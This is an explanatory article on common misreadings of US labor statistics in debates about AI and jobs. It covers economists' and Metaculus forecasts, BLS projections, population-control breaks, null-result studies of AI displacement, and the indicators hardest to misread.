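They rounded 11.3 million to 10 million because the calculation is imprecise, and described the result as "around 10 million lost jobs". But the 11.3 million are people missing from the labor force, which includes people who are looking for work. With the same participation rates, the difference in employment would be 10.8 million if unemployment were 5 percent in both scenarios, and about 18 million if it were 5 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress.

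The figure compares two possible labor forces in 2050 and is not a count of layoffs. The missing workers could include young people who never found a first job and older people who retired early because AI had made their savings grow. Those retirees would not have been displaced. Karger and colleagues caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too, so the gap does not isolate AI's effect.

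Their population figure makes the estimate too low, as they acknowledge. CBO's *Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects an adult population of 301 million in 2056, and 4.2 percentage points of that would be 12.6 million people.

A headline without the condition would need a much smaller number. The median economist's overall forecast for 2050 is 0.9 point below the forecast for slow progress, which is about 2.4 million people. Another way to estimate it is to weight each scenario by its probability. HRD gives the median for moderate progress as 57.0 percent, or 2.2 points below slow progress:

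0.47 × 2.2 + 0.14 × 4.2 ≈ 1.6 points

That is about 4.4 million people. The two answers differ because medians, unlike averages, don't have to add up across scenarios. Either way, the economists' overall expectation is less than half of the 10 million in the headline.

### Why the 2030 forecast is hard to score

By July 2026, the published participation rate had fallen to 61.4 percent. Three quarters of the decline that the median economist expected by 2030 had apparently happened in eighteen months. Anyone comparing the published rate with the forecast could conclude that economists had badly underestimated AI.

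The new population controls caused part of that fall, lowering the rate by about 0.4 point. The forecasters could not have seen this in the published rate, because their survey closed in February 2026 and BLS first included the new controls in the figures it published in March. CBO and BLS also used the old rates in their projections. CBO's data were from early December 2025, and BLS published its projection for 2034 in August 2025.

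A forecast of 61.0 percent on the old basis equals about 60.6 percent on the new one. If BLS publishes a rate of 61.0 percent for January 2030, the median forecast will seem exactly right, although participation will have fallen by 0.4 point less than forecast. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts, but almost as large as the half point that the economists attribute to AI.

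Karger and colleagues mix the two bases in a footnote, where they measure a 7-point drop from the February 2026 rate, which uses the new controls, to a forecast that economists made under the old ones. Measured from the January 2025 rate of 62.6 percent, the drop would be 7.6 points, and AI's share of it would be 55 percent instead of 60. The 4.2-point difference between the scenarios is more reliable because the same economists made both forecasts from the same starting point, so an error in that starting point largely cancels out.

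By November, participation had recovered to 61.8 percent. If aging continues to lower it by a quarter of a point a year, it will be about 61.0 percent in January 2030 even if AI has no effect. If older people increasingly stay in work, as BLS expects, it will be nearer 61.3 percent. The median forecast could therefore be accurate without supporting the economists' view of AI.

### What BLS assumes about population and AI

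BLS also projects total employment ten years ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected it to grow by 3.1 percent between 2024 and 2034, from 170.0 million to 175.2 million. This total counts jobs, including self-employment. BLS's *Labor supply and factors affecting productivity* (2025) gives the matching figures for people:

| Measure | 2024 | 2034 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult population | 268.6 million | 283.9 million | +5.7% |
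| Participation rate | 62.6% | 61.1% | −1.5 points |
| Labor force | 168.1 million | 173.5 million | +3.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.1% | +0.1 point |
| Employed people | 161.3 million | 166.3 million | +3.1% |
| Employment-population ratio | 60.1% | 58.6% | −1.5 points |

Employment rises while the share of adults with jobs falls, because the population grows faster than employment. The 3.1 percent can be rebuilt from the population, participation and unemployment figures:

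1.057 × (61.1 / 62.6) × (0.959 / 0.960) ≈ 1.031

To project the labor force, the Bureau of Labor Statistics starts from Census Bureau population projections and multiplies the number of people in each demographic group by a participation rate modeled on past trends. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that the projection for 2034 leaves out changes in immigration after 2024.

The unemployment rate in the BLS projection comes from an assumption that the economy will be at full employment in the projection's final year. BLS makes this assumption so that a recession or boom doesn't distort the long-term trend. The assumption also means the projection can't show mass unemployment, whatever the cause.

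BLS considers AI when it projects employment in individual occupations. It expected employment to fall by 5.1 percent among claims adjusters and 5.5 percent among customer service representatives, and to grow by 10.1 percent in computer and mathematical occupations. But it assumes technology will change the economy at its historical pace, and says its methods "are not designed to account for rapid change". Its adjustments for AI mainly affect the projected mix of occupations, while projected total employment depends largely on how many people are available to work.

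BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, slightly raises expected employment growth to 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2035, or 5.9 million jobs. It lowers projected growth in computer and mathematical occupations from the previous year's figure to 7.3 percent. BLS says it adjusts for new technologies conservatively, for example when there is convincing evidence of long-term structural change. It advises readers to focus more on the direction and relative size of changes than on exact numbers.

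Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) says the new BLS projections "paint a more nuanced picture" than "all the talk of an AI job apocalypse". The projections suggest where AI might create work, such as in data centers and electricity supply. But they aren't evidence that AI won't eliminate jobs on a large scale, because BLS assumes from the start that it won't.

Confusing rates with levels can also make the same projections look worse than they are. Indeed Hiring Lab writes that the US labor force is "quietly shrinking" and will be smaller by 2034, but the figures it analyzes show the labor force growing by 5.4 million. It correctly calculates that there will be 4.3 million fewer workers than if participation stayed at 62.6 percent, but this compares the projected labor force with a hypothetical one, not today's.

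### Metaculus and BLS

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, are more pessimistic about employment. When Metaculus launched its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* in 2026, they expected employment to be about 3 percent lower in 2035 than in 2025. Metaculus contrasted this with BLS's projection of about 3 percent growth. The hub's median forecast, which changes as people update their predictions, has since dropped to −4 percent for 2035. It is +1 percent for 2027 and −0.5 percent for 2030.

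The original gap of about 6 percentage points amounts to more than 10 million jobs. Metaculus argues that AI will cause most of the change its forecasters expect. It treats the BLS projection as what would happen with little or no AI, and reasons that aging can't explain the gap because BLS already accounts for aging.

The argument works only if the forecasters expect about the same population as BLS. If the adult population didn't grow, employment would fall 2.5 percent at BLS's participation and unemployment rates, close to the original Metaculus forecast and without any additional effect from AI. If the population grew half as much as BLS assumes, employment would barely rise. Metaculus tells its forecasters to assume "broad stability in global population size", which doesn't specify how many immigrants will enter or leave the United States.

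The population still appears to be growing. At October's rate of 128,000 adults a month, it would grow by about 1.5 million a year, almost exactly the pace BLS assumed. But the monthly figure comes from Census Bureau estimates, which could be wrong about immigration.

The forecasters' written reasons are better evidence that they are thinking of AI. Ľuboš Saloky, one of five professional forecasters whom Metaculus employs on the project, expects employment to fall by about 11 percent by 2035, a figure that includes people who become discouraged and leave the labor force. He describes AI as "labor saving". Another, Patrick Molgaard, thinks displacement could be slower than the technology allows. He points out that employment of photographic process workers took five years to halve after their work had become almost obsolete.

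A direct test would be to ask the same people what they would expect without further AI progress. Metaculus has started to do this with *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be*, which assumes AI stops improving on benchmarks and which 35 people have answered. If their forecasts for that case were close to their overall forecasts, AI progress could not be the main reason for the expected decline. As with the economists' scenarios, any mistake about population that affected both forecasts would largely cancel out. The comparison would still miss the effect of today's AI on employment as more companies adopt it.

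### Converting levels into rates

A fall of 3 percent in employment sounds similar to the economists' expected fall of 1.6 points, or 2.6 percent, in participation. It is actually much larger, because the number of adults is growing. If the population grew as BLS projected and employment fell by 3 percent, the employment-population ratio would drop from 60.1 to 55.1 percent. That could happen in different ways:

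- If unemployment stayed at 4.1 percent, participation would have to fall to 57.5 percent.
- If participation fell only to 61.1 percent, as BLS expects, unemployment would have to rise to almost 10 percent.

A participation forecast would reflect job losses if the people who lost work stopped looking for it, but not if they kept looking, because unemployed job seekers still count as part of the labor force. Someone who expected AI to cause mass unemployment could therefore agree with BLS about participation in 2034 while expecting far fewer people to have jobs than BLS does.

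The two groups' forecasts for 2030 are close when both are expressed as a change in employment. Population growth of 3 percent over five years and a fall in participation from 62.6 to 61.0 percent would leave employment about 0.4 percent higher if the unemployment rate didn't change. If the unemployment rate instead rose from 4 to 5 percent, employment would be about 0.7 percent lower. The Metaculus median, −0.5 percent, is within that range.

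Neither measure includes working hours. At the launch, Metaculus forecasters expected the average workweek to shrink from 38 to 34 hours by 2035. Together with 3 percent fewer people in work, that would cut total hours by about 13 percent. They now expect the workweek to shrink by only about two hours. Even if employment matched the BLS projection, shorter hours could reduce the total amount of paid work.

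### Defining a forecast question

A question such as "What will labor force participation be in 2030?" doesn't specify whether the answer is an annual average or the rate for one month, or which BLS rate to use, since BLS publishes rates with and without seasonal adjustment. A single summer month would be a poor choice, given how sharply participation fell and recovered in 2026. Averaging over a quarter or a year would also reduce sampling error.

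The question should also specify how to handle BLS's updates to the population controls, which will normally happen several times between the end of the survey and January 2030. A forecasting site could add up the effects of these updates, using comparisons like the one BLS published for December 2025, and remove them from the final result. Forecasters then wouldn't gain or lose points because the Census Bureau had revised its estimate of the number of people in their seventies.

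Forecasters asked to predict a country's employment level must also be given an assumed adult population or asked to predict it separately. Asking for the employment-population ratio instead avoids most of this problem, but aging still affects the ratio unless the question fixes the age mix or covers only a narrow age group.

An employment forecast doesn't isolate AI's contribution, even if the question is precise. To estimate that contribution, forecasters need to answer the same question under different assumptions about AI, as in the survey by Karger and colleagues. The forecast date also needs to leave time for each scenario to affect the outcome. In that survey, the rapid scenario could be reached as late as the end of 2030, but the first participation forecast was for the beginning of that year. Even if the scenario came true, some of its effects on work might not have appeared by then.

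### The 62 percent in *AI 2040*

One undefined term can cause a large error. *AI 2040: Plan A* gives an "employment rate" of 62 percent. A reader took this to be 100 percent minus the unemployment rate, which would mean 38 percent of the labor force was out of work. The authors issued a correction.

"Employment rate" is normally another name for the employment-population ratio, but it is easy to misread because "employment rate" and "unemployment rate" sound as if they should add up to 100 percent. The employment-population ratio in the United States was 59.3 percent in October 2026, so 62 percent would be slightly better than today.

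If 38 percent of the labor force were unemployed and participation stayed at its October level of 61.9 percent, only about 38 percent of adults would have jobs:

0.619 × (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.384

In today's adult population, that is about 106 million workers, compared with 171 million if 62 percent of adults had jobs.

An employment rate also needs an age range. In October, 80.7 percent of prime-age adults had jobs, so a rate of 62 percent for that group would mean that almost a quarter of those jobs had disappeared. Writing "62 percent of people aged 16 and over have jobs" rules out both misreadings.

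## Low unemployment and null results read as proof of no displacement

US unemployment is close to 4 percent, which is strong evidence that AI has not caused mass unemployment but much weaker evidence that it has displaced nobody, because displaced workers may find other jobs or stop looking. Researchers who compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones have mostly found no clear difference in employment or unemployment. This null result means that they can't statistically distinguish the estimated difference from zero, but people often quote it as if the difference were zero.

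### Claims that AI isn't taking jobs

Such claims became common in the second half of 2026. The Economist wrote that AI might eventually make many people unemployable, "but there is no sign of it yet", according to Slashdot's *The Jobs Apocalypse Is Postponed. An AI Jobs Boom Is Here* (2026). *One Million Jobs, Zero Apocalypse* (Bolt, 2026) credited AI with a million new American jobs. *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions* (Hallas, 2026) reported that experts found the job market "far more positive than forecast". In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith based his case on the share of prime-age adults with jobs, which is near its record high.

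An earlier ITIF essay goes further, asserting that technological disruption "has no real bearing on total employment". Its chart shows quarterly job losses falling for decades as a share of employment. But the essay acknowledges that the data stop in 2024, before the AI job losses it disputes had supposedly begun.

Some writers are more careful. In *The data does not show mass unemployment*, Lemire (2026) wrote only that if AI is causing mass unemployment among software developers, it isn't visible in the data yet.

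A careful claim can become a sweeping one when others repeat it. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. He also noted that hiring of young people had softened in exposed jobs. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 summarized his essay in *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026) ("Anthropic: AI has not caused unemployment to rise"). The outlet begins by saying that AI hasn't taken anyone's job, at least so far. Further down, it mentions young workers and says that McCrory put a 12-month limit on his judgment.

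### What the unemployment rate misses

McCrory cited June's unemployment rate of 4.2 percent as a sign of full employment. Ott (2026), in *US jobless claims dip modestly to 215,000 last week*, reports that the rate fell from 4.3 percent in May mostly because many people without work had given up looking. The labor force shrank by 720,000 in June. If all of those people had been looking for work, the rate would have been about 4.6 percent.

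June was therefore a poor month to choose, but the choice didn't much affect McCrory's conclusion. By November, participation had partly recovered and unemployment was even lower, so people leaving the labor force can't explain most of the low rate.

Skepticism about a low unemployment rate can also go too far. Wiseman (2026), in *The number of Americans applying for jobless aid slips to 203,000*, explained the low rate partly by the "more than 1.3 million people" who had dropped out of the labor force in a year. But January's new population controls could account for the whole drop, so the figure is not evidence that people giving up their job search held the rate down.

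### What jobless claims miss

Jobless claims are new applications for unemployment benefits, which the Labor Department counts every week. In early November 2026, their four-week average was 195,000, the lowest on record, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Economists use claims as a proxy for layoffs, and they are informative for that purpose. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1 percent of payrolls.

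But if an insurer replaces departing claims handlers with software, nobody files for unemployment benefits. Graduates looking for a first job generally can't get benefits, and neither can most freelancers. *Labor Department marks low layoffs milestone* (Brown, 2026) accordingly described the record as stability on the "firing" side of the labor market. The hiring side looked worse. In early October, when unemployment claims had been below 200,000 for four weeks, the number of people unemployed for more than six months was at a five-year high, according to *Unemployment benefit claims dipped slightly last week as layoffs remain low* (Rugaber, 2026).

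Severance pay can also delay claims. In some states, people can't collect benefits while their severance lasts, so someone who loses a job in November with three months' pay may not file until February. This could hide a very recent wave of layoffs, but not one from 2024 or 2025, because those workers would have filed by now.

### Lower pay and fewer hours

The unemployment rate doesn't rise when a worker loses most of her hours to AI, or when a financial analyst loses her job to it and takes a shop job at half the pay, because both count as employed.

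Pay data might show some of this. Goldman Sachs puts wage growth at about 3.5 percent and calls it "a subdued pace", but slow wage growth has many possible causes. Displacement can also raise average pay. Lemire notes that developers' average salary was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2021, at $148,000. Suppose a company employs 80 senior developers at $160,000 and 20 junior ones at $90,000, for an average of $146,000. If it stops replacing juniors who leave and only 10 remain, the average rises to about $152,000, though nobody has had a raise. This is a composition effect, and someone who sees only the average could mistake the loss of junior jobs for good news.

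### The Yale Budget Lab's tracking of occupations

Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab looked beyond the headline rates and measured how quickly the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, had changed since ChatGPT's release. They reasoned in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the jobs at greatest risk should employ fewer people. They found broad stability instead.

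Rogelberg reported that they also found no change in how long people from highly exposed jobs stayed unemployed. In a separate review for Brookings, Jed Kolko notes that the mix of jobs has changed about as fast as it did after the commercial computer era began in 1984 and the commercial internet era began in 1996.

The occupational mix is good for detecting upheaval but not smaller losses. If AI displaced half a million people and all of them moved to other occupations, the mix would shift by only 0.3 percentage point. The mix also doesn't change when an occupation replaces beginners with experienced workers but stays the same size.

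In 2026 the Budget Lab added a more formal test that compares exposed occupations with a weighted blend of other occupations. For an average occupation, the margin of error is around 4 percent of its employment. It looks tiny when expressed as a share of total employment, about 0.008 percentage point, because there are several hundred occupations and the average one has about 0.2 percent of all jobs.

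### Eckhardt and Goldschlag on unemployment

Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared their unemployment rates. Between 2022 and early 2025, the rate rose 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.94 points in the least exposed.

They then looked for displaced workers who would not be counted as unemployed. Workers in the most exposed group were the least likely to have left the labor force a year later, and that likelihood had been roughly flat since 2022. These workers also weren't moving to less exposed occupations more often than before. The findings answer the objection that displaced workers stop looking for work, at least up to early 2025.

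The economists repeated the analysis with other exposure measures, five in all. On two of them, unemployment rose 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else. Eckhardt and Goldschlag call these differences "really quite small" and warn that AI may not have caused them. If the most exposed group is a fifth of the labor force, the differences amount to about 70,000 to 100,000 more unemployed people.

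SIEPR has since extended the main comparison into 2026, and unemployment has now risen since 2022 by 0.77 point in the most exposed group and 0.85 point in the least exposed. SIEPR concludes that unemployment isn't rising faster among exposed workers, which is true of the whole period. But the gap between the two increases has shrunk from 0.64 point to 0.08. If both calculations start from the same point, unemployment has risen by almost half a point among the most exposed workers since early 2025 and fallen slightly among the least exposed.

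This is the direction one would expect if AI had begun to displace people, though the federal job cuts of 2025 also hit office workers, and some of the change may be sampling error. The 2025 figures leave out most of the convergence, so they are out of date as a summary of the evidence.

Another problem with the comparison is that exposed workers are better educated and usually do better in a weak labor market. If their unemployment would normally have risen less than other workers', an equal rise in both groups could hide some effect of AI. AI could also displace workers in the comparison group. Eckhardt and Goldschlag give the example of a skilled worker who uses AI to finish her own tasks faster and takes over the work of a less skilled colleague. The colleague loses the job, even though the skilled worker is the one in the exposed occupation.

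### Anthropic's observed-exposure study

Anthropic's *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory, relies on a measure closer to actual use, called "observed exposure." This measure counts tasks that a language model could in theory speed up and that people use Claude for at work. It gives full weight to automated use and half weight to use in which a person works with Claude. Computer programmers score 75 percent, while about 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

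They compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and those with an exposure score of zero. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate has risen slightly more among the exposed workers, but the difference is not statistically significant. McCrory's July update, which used newer data, again found that the exposed workers' position had not worsened relative to the others'. Anthropic sells the technology, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been predicting severe job losses, so the finding is not just a restatement of the company's message.

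Massenkoff and McCrory are unusually clear about what they could have missed. They estimate that they could detect an effect only if the unemployment rate of exposed workers rose by about one percentage point more than that of the comparison group, which is roughly 425,000 additional unemployed people.

The number of people displaced could be much larger, because most people don't stay unemployed for long. About 45 percent of unemployed people leave unemployment each month, either for a job or because they stop looking. Suppose AI displaces 100,000 people a month from exposed jobs and all of them start looking for work. The number unemployed at any one time levels off at:

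100,000 / 0.45 ≈ 222,000

That raises the exposed group's unemployment rate by about half a point, which the study would probably not detect. After three years, though, AI would have displaced 3.6 million people. A comparison of employment would be more likely to detect the loss, because exposed occupations would have lost almost a tenth of their workers.

The study's unemployment comparison also leaves out people looking for a first job, because researchers sort unemployed people by their last occupation. For this reason, Massenkoff and McCrory looked separately at hiring of young workers and found tentative signs that it had slowed in exposed jobs. The original chart of that result had its two labels reversed, and Anthropic corrected it on March 8, according to TechInformed.

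### Several studies, one survey

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) concluded that AI's overall effect on employment was probably small, citing four studies that found at most small changes. All four use the household survey, as do Massenkoff and McCrory. The four studies use different exposure measures and methods, so their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one choice of method. But their samples of American workers aren't independent, so if the survey happens to include too few displaced people, all four studies will tend to understate displacement.

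### What the null results can rule out

In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026, revised November), Meng and Chen ask how much displacement could have happened without these studies detecting it. They start from surveys of how people use AI at work.

1. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their work hours. They reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Over the period of the main comparison, each hour with AI saved about 0.36 hour, or 22 minutes.
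2. Now suppose employers turned every saved hour into lost employment. Meng and Chen call this full conversion. An occupation that used AI for 10 percent of its work time would then lose about 3.6 percent of its employment. The benchmark is therefore 0.36.
3. Meng and Chen repeated the Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations, using the household survey from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in the more exposed occupations grew by 1.3 log points more. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.0 log points less to 7.6 more.
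4. To connect the two, they assumed that workers' AI time is proportional to their occupation's observed exposure. Their figures imply that workers in the more exposed occupations used AI for about 12.8 percentage points more of their work time.

Full conversion would therefore have produced a relative decline of about 4.6 percent (0.36 × 12.8), and the interval includes declines of up to about 5 percent (0.39 × 12.8). Since 0.39 is larger than 0.36, the comparison can't rule out full conversion. (Meng and Chen's exact calculation is not quite linear, but the simple multiplication comes very close.)

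They did the same with an earlier comparison by Bharat Chandar, one of the Stanford economists who studied young workers. The employment figures are in log points.

| Comparison | Estimated difference | 95% interval | Upper bound | Full-conversion benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab, 2022 to 2026 | +1.3 | −5.0 to +7.6 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Budget Lab, with the 2015–2019 trend removed | +1.6 | −4.9 to +8.2 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
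| Chandar, late 2022 to early 2025 | +0.6 | −4.9 to +6.3 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The Budget Lab result is close enough that technical choices can change it. In an earlier version of the calculation, which used 499 simulations, the comparison with the trend removed ruled out full conversion. It no longer did when Meng and Chen ran almost two million. The difference between 0.38 and 0.36 is too small to read much into.

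A different source, a large government survey of employers, gives a similar result. Across 686 occupations, employment growth between May 2022 and May 2025 had no clear relationship with exposure. With the same estimate, the test could rule out full conversion only if its standard error were at least 51 percent smaller. The null result also depends on comparing occupations within the same broad group, such as office jobs. Without that control, exposed occupations grew significantly more slowly, but they may already have been growing more slowly between 2016 and 2019, before generative AI.

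### The assumptions behind the bounds

Meng and Chen call their bounds conditional because they assume that employment responds to AI time in the same way in every occupation, and that the people in the time-use surveys resemble those in the employment data. They also assume that employment in exposed occupations and the comparison group would have followed similar trends without AI, and that displacement in exposed occupations doesn't affect the comparison group. If displaced programmers become teachers, for example, the comparison group grows and the relative decline looks larger than the actual loss. Meng and Chen also made some of their choices after seeing the results.

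The assumption that time spent using AI is proportional to exposure matters most. Across 22 broad occupation groups, AI time rose only about 23 percent as fast with exposure as assumed. This estimate is imprecise and may not hold for individual occupations. If it did hold for them, the two groups' AI use would differ by about 3 points of work time instead of 13, and full conversion would cause a relative decline of only about 1 percent, which the household survey would have almost no chance of detecting. If AI use were instead at least a tenth more concentrated in exposed occupations than assumed, the Budget Lab comparison would rule out full conversion.

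### Not ruled out is not the same as likely

Citing Meng and Chen as evidence that AI has displaced millions of people would be just as wrong. All three estimates in the table are slightly positive, so exposed occupations did a little better than others, if anything. The first interval includes both a relative loss of 5 percent and a relative gain of 7.6 percent, so it is no better evidence that AI is destroying jobs than that AI is creating them.

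Full conversion of saved hours into lost jobs is also an extreme case. Workers can use the time they save to produce more, check their work or take longer breaks. In Census data that SIEPR cites, only 5 percent of firms report any effect of AI on their employment, and as many report gains as losses. Employers' reports are weak evidence, but these don't suggest that most saved hours are turning into lost jobs.

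AI can displace workers inside firms even if total employment doesn't fall. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of spending on labor with about three cents of spending on AI. According to the paper, this doesn't imply a national loss of jobs, since demand for other workers could grow faster. Noah Smith similarly argues that automation can create jobs as easily as destroy them. If he is right, AI is taking some people's jobs, contrary to his title, and creating enough others to make up for it.

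### How large a shock would be visible

The best argument for the null results is that a large shock would already have appeared in the data. Two rows of the table show such scenarios, worked out by Massenkoff and McCrory. The other two rows use their detection limit and the calculation of 100,000 displaced people a month, with rough national figures.

| Scenario | Unemployment in the most exposed quarter | National unemployment | Would the study detect it? |
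|---|---|---|---|
| The most exposed tenth of workers all lose their jobs | 3% to 43% | 4% to 13% | Yes |
| A "Great Recession for white-collar workers" | 3% to 6% | 4% to about 4.8% | Yes |
| The detection limit | 3% to 4% | 4% to about 4.3% | Barely |
| 100,000 people displaced a month | 3% to 3.5% | 4% to about 4.1% | Probably not |

Employment comparisons have a different limit. The interval in the re-estimated Budget Lab comparison excludes relative declines of more than about 5 percent. If the more exposed occupations account for a third of the country's jobs, a 5 percent decline is about 2.7 million jobs. A much larger loss, without gains elsewhere in the same occupations, would be hard to reconcile with the data.

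The national totals further narrow the range of possible net losses. If employers had cut jobs in proportion to all the time AI had saved by mid-2026, 2.2 percent of hours, about 3.6 million jobs would be gone. With nothing to offset that loss, the share of prime-age adults with jobs would be almost two percentage points lower than it would have been without AI. That share is near its record high. So either most of the saved time did not lead to job losses, or other hiring has made up for most of them. The null results don't show which happened, and the difference matters to the people who lost work even if total employment stays high.

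This evidence does count against the most dramatic predictions. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Even 10 percent would mean about 10 million more unemployed people than in October 2026. Richard Hanania, a political writer whom Lichtenberg quotes, says, "You have to try really hard to see any progression toward that point." He is right about the first eighteen months, but the period Amodei gave runs until 2030.

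### Low unemployment before a recession

Goldman Sachs economists think the displacement is only delayed. They expect low hiring and low layoffs to continue for about another year before AI has a larger effect. They point out that routine jobs, such as those of clerks and machine operators, disappeared mostly during recessions and didn't come back. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9 percent of workers. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab likewise sees the next recession as the big test of AI's effect on the labor market.

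The history is a good reason not to treat a null result from an expansion as a forecast. But the claim that the losses are still to come is also a forecast, and low unemployment can't confirm it. McCrory doesn't think AI will noticeably raise unemployment by mid-2027, and Goldman's economists don't expect the larger effects to begin until after 2027. If unemployment is still about 4 percent in the summer of 2027, that figure will fit both forecasts, so it won't help anyone choose between them.

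## Which indicators are hardest to misread

The prime-age employment-population ratio, the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs, is the best single measure of whether fewer Americans have work. It is a poor early warning, though, because job losses confined to beginners would barely change it. Comparisons of young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI are better for detecting such losses early.

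The table compares these two indicators with four others. The hires rate is the number of people hired in a month as a percentage of employment. It comes from a monthly BLS survey of employers, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) gives the latest figure.

| Indicator | Latest value | Source | Errors it blocks | Errors it still allows |
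|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime-age employment-population ratio | 80.7%, November 2026 | Berger | Reading retirements as job losses; missing people who stop looking | Overlooking workers under 25, shorter hours and lower pay |
| Participation at fixed age shares | Roughly unchanged from December 2025 to November 2026 | Calculated from Bick | Reading aging or new population controls as people giving up | Overlooking people who lose jobs and keep looking |
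| Hires rate; share of unemployed people who leave unemployment in a month | 3.4%; about 31%, October 2026 | Irwin; calculated from Bureau of Labor Statistics | Reading few layoffs as a healthy job market | Confusing industries with occupations; counting people who give up as having found work |
| Hours and wages | 34.4 hours a week, October 2026; hourly pay up 3.0% in the year to November | Bureau of Labor Statistics; Rainey | Treating a pay cut or a much shorter week as no change | Reading a change in who has jobs as a change in pay |
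| Employment by age and exposure within firms | 5% shortfall at ages 22–25, not statistically significant, June 2026 | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Missing losses among the young; blaming AI for a firm's bad year | Treating one payroll company's clients as the whole country |
| Hours of AI use by occupation | 4.1% to 6.3% of work hours across all occupations, late 2024 to mid-2026 | Meng and Chen | Reading what AI could do as what people use it for | Assuming that saved time becomes lost jobs |

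### Prime-age employment

The prime-age ratio falls when someone aged 25 to 54 loses her job, whether or not she looks for another. In November 2026, when the unemployment rate fell as the labor force shrank, the prime-age ratio didn't change. The ratio for all adults didn't change either, according to Gould's *A weakening labor market*.

The prime-age ratio was also 80.7 percent in December 2025, when Scheid (2026) reported that younger workers were having near-historic trouble finding jobs. Both can be true because the ratio excludes everyone under 25, the group in which researchers most often report early effects of AI. A similar ratio for people aged 20 to 24 would cover part of that group. But many people that age are students, so readers could mistake a drop caused by rising college enrollment for displacement by AI.

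Small job losses are hard to see in the prime-age ratio too. There are about 130 million prime-age adults, so a tenth of a percentage point is about 130,000 people. The margin of error is probably a little wider than for all adults because the sample is smaller. Prime-age participation fell by about 0.6 point in June 2026 alone, so a three-month average is safer than any one report.

### Holding age shares fixed

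A figure that covers all ages has to deal with aging. Economists do this by keeping each age group's share of the population at its level in a chosen base period, so that only the groups' own rates can change the result:

participation at fixed age shares = Σ (group's share in the base period × group's rate now)

Suppose a country has only two age groups, and the older one grows quickly.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 with year 1 shares |
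|---|---|---|---|
| Younger adults' share of the population | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Younger adults' participation rate | 75% | 76% | 76% |
| Older adults' share of the population | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Older adults' participation rate | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Overall participation rate | 58.5% | 54.0% | 59.5% |

Participation rises by one point in both groups, but the headline rate falls by 4.5 points because many more adults are now in the group that mostly doesn't work. If each group's share of the adult population is held fixed, the overall rate rises by one point, matching the rise within each group.

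The choice of base period can determine whether the overall rate rises or falls. Suppose younger adults' participation had instead fallen by one point and older adults' had risen by two. With the year 1 shares, the overall rate would fall by 0.1 point (−0.7 + 0.6). With the year 2 shares, it would rise by 0.2 point (−0.6 + 0.8). Bick's calculation for 2026 avoids this choice by averaging the starting and ending shares.

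Holding the shares fixed also removes most of the break caused by the January 2026 population controls, so almost none of the fall in participation since December 2025 remains.

The participation rate still doesn't reflect job losses among people who keep looking for work. Economists can capture those losses by applying the same weights to each group's employment-population ratio.

### Chandar's definition of net job loss

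The Wall Street Journal recently asked a panel of economists whether AI would lead to net job loss. Five said it would, eight expected no change and two expected growth. Chandar, one of the five, explains in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that he took the question to mean whether AI would raise or lower the prime-age participation rate. The question didn't specify a period, so he assumed about 50 years. Some of the panel's disagreement may therefore be about what the question meant.

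Chandar's definition is better than leaving "net job loss" undefined. It uses a rate that BLS already publishes, it leaves out most students and retired people, and population growth doesn't distort it. But it has several problems.

The prime-age participation rate doesn't distinguish people with jobs from people looking for them. If it stayed at 84 percent while unemployment in the group rose from 4 to 10 percent, the share with jobs would fall from about 81 to 76 percent. Around 6.6 million more people would be out of work, but by Chandar's definition there would be no net job loss. The prime-age employment-population ratio would solve this problem and keep the participation rate's advantages.

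The participation rate can also fall because people are better off. Chandar expects it to fall mainly because AI will make people rich enough to work less, and he doubts that most people will be unable to find jobs. In his example, the government pays everyone a million dollars a year and many people happily quit. But the rate would also fall if people couldn't find jobs. Wages could help distinguish the two cases, because pay should tend to rise if fewer people want to work and fall if employers want fewer workers.

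Chandar's definition also leaves out hours worked, which he calls a very reasonable alternative. He notes that people in Western countries worked around 40 percent more in the mid-19th century than they do today, and that the decline came mostly from shorter hours rather than lower participation. If AI reduces work in the same way, his definition will miss most of the reduction. The definition also excludes workers under 25, although his research with Brynjolfsson and Chen found slower hiring in that group.

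### Hiring and job-finding

The hires rate falls when employers stop replacing people who leave, a change that layoff figures don't capture. But BLS publishes the rate by industry, not by occupation or age, so it can't show which workers employers have stopped hiring. It also includes people who move straight from one employer to another.

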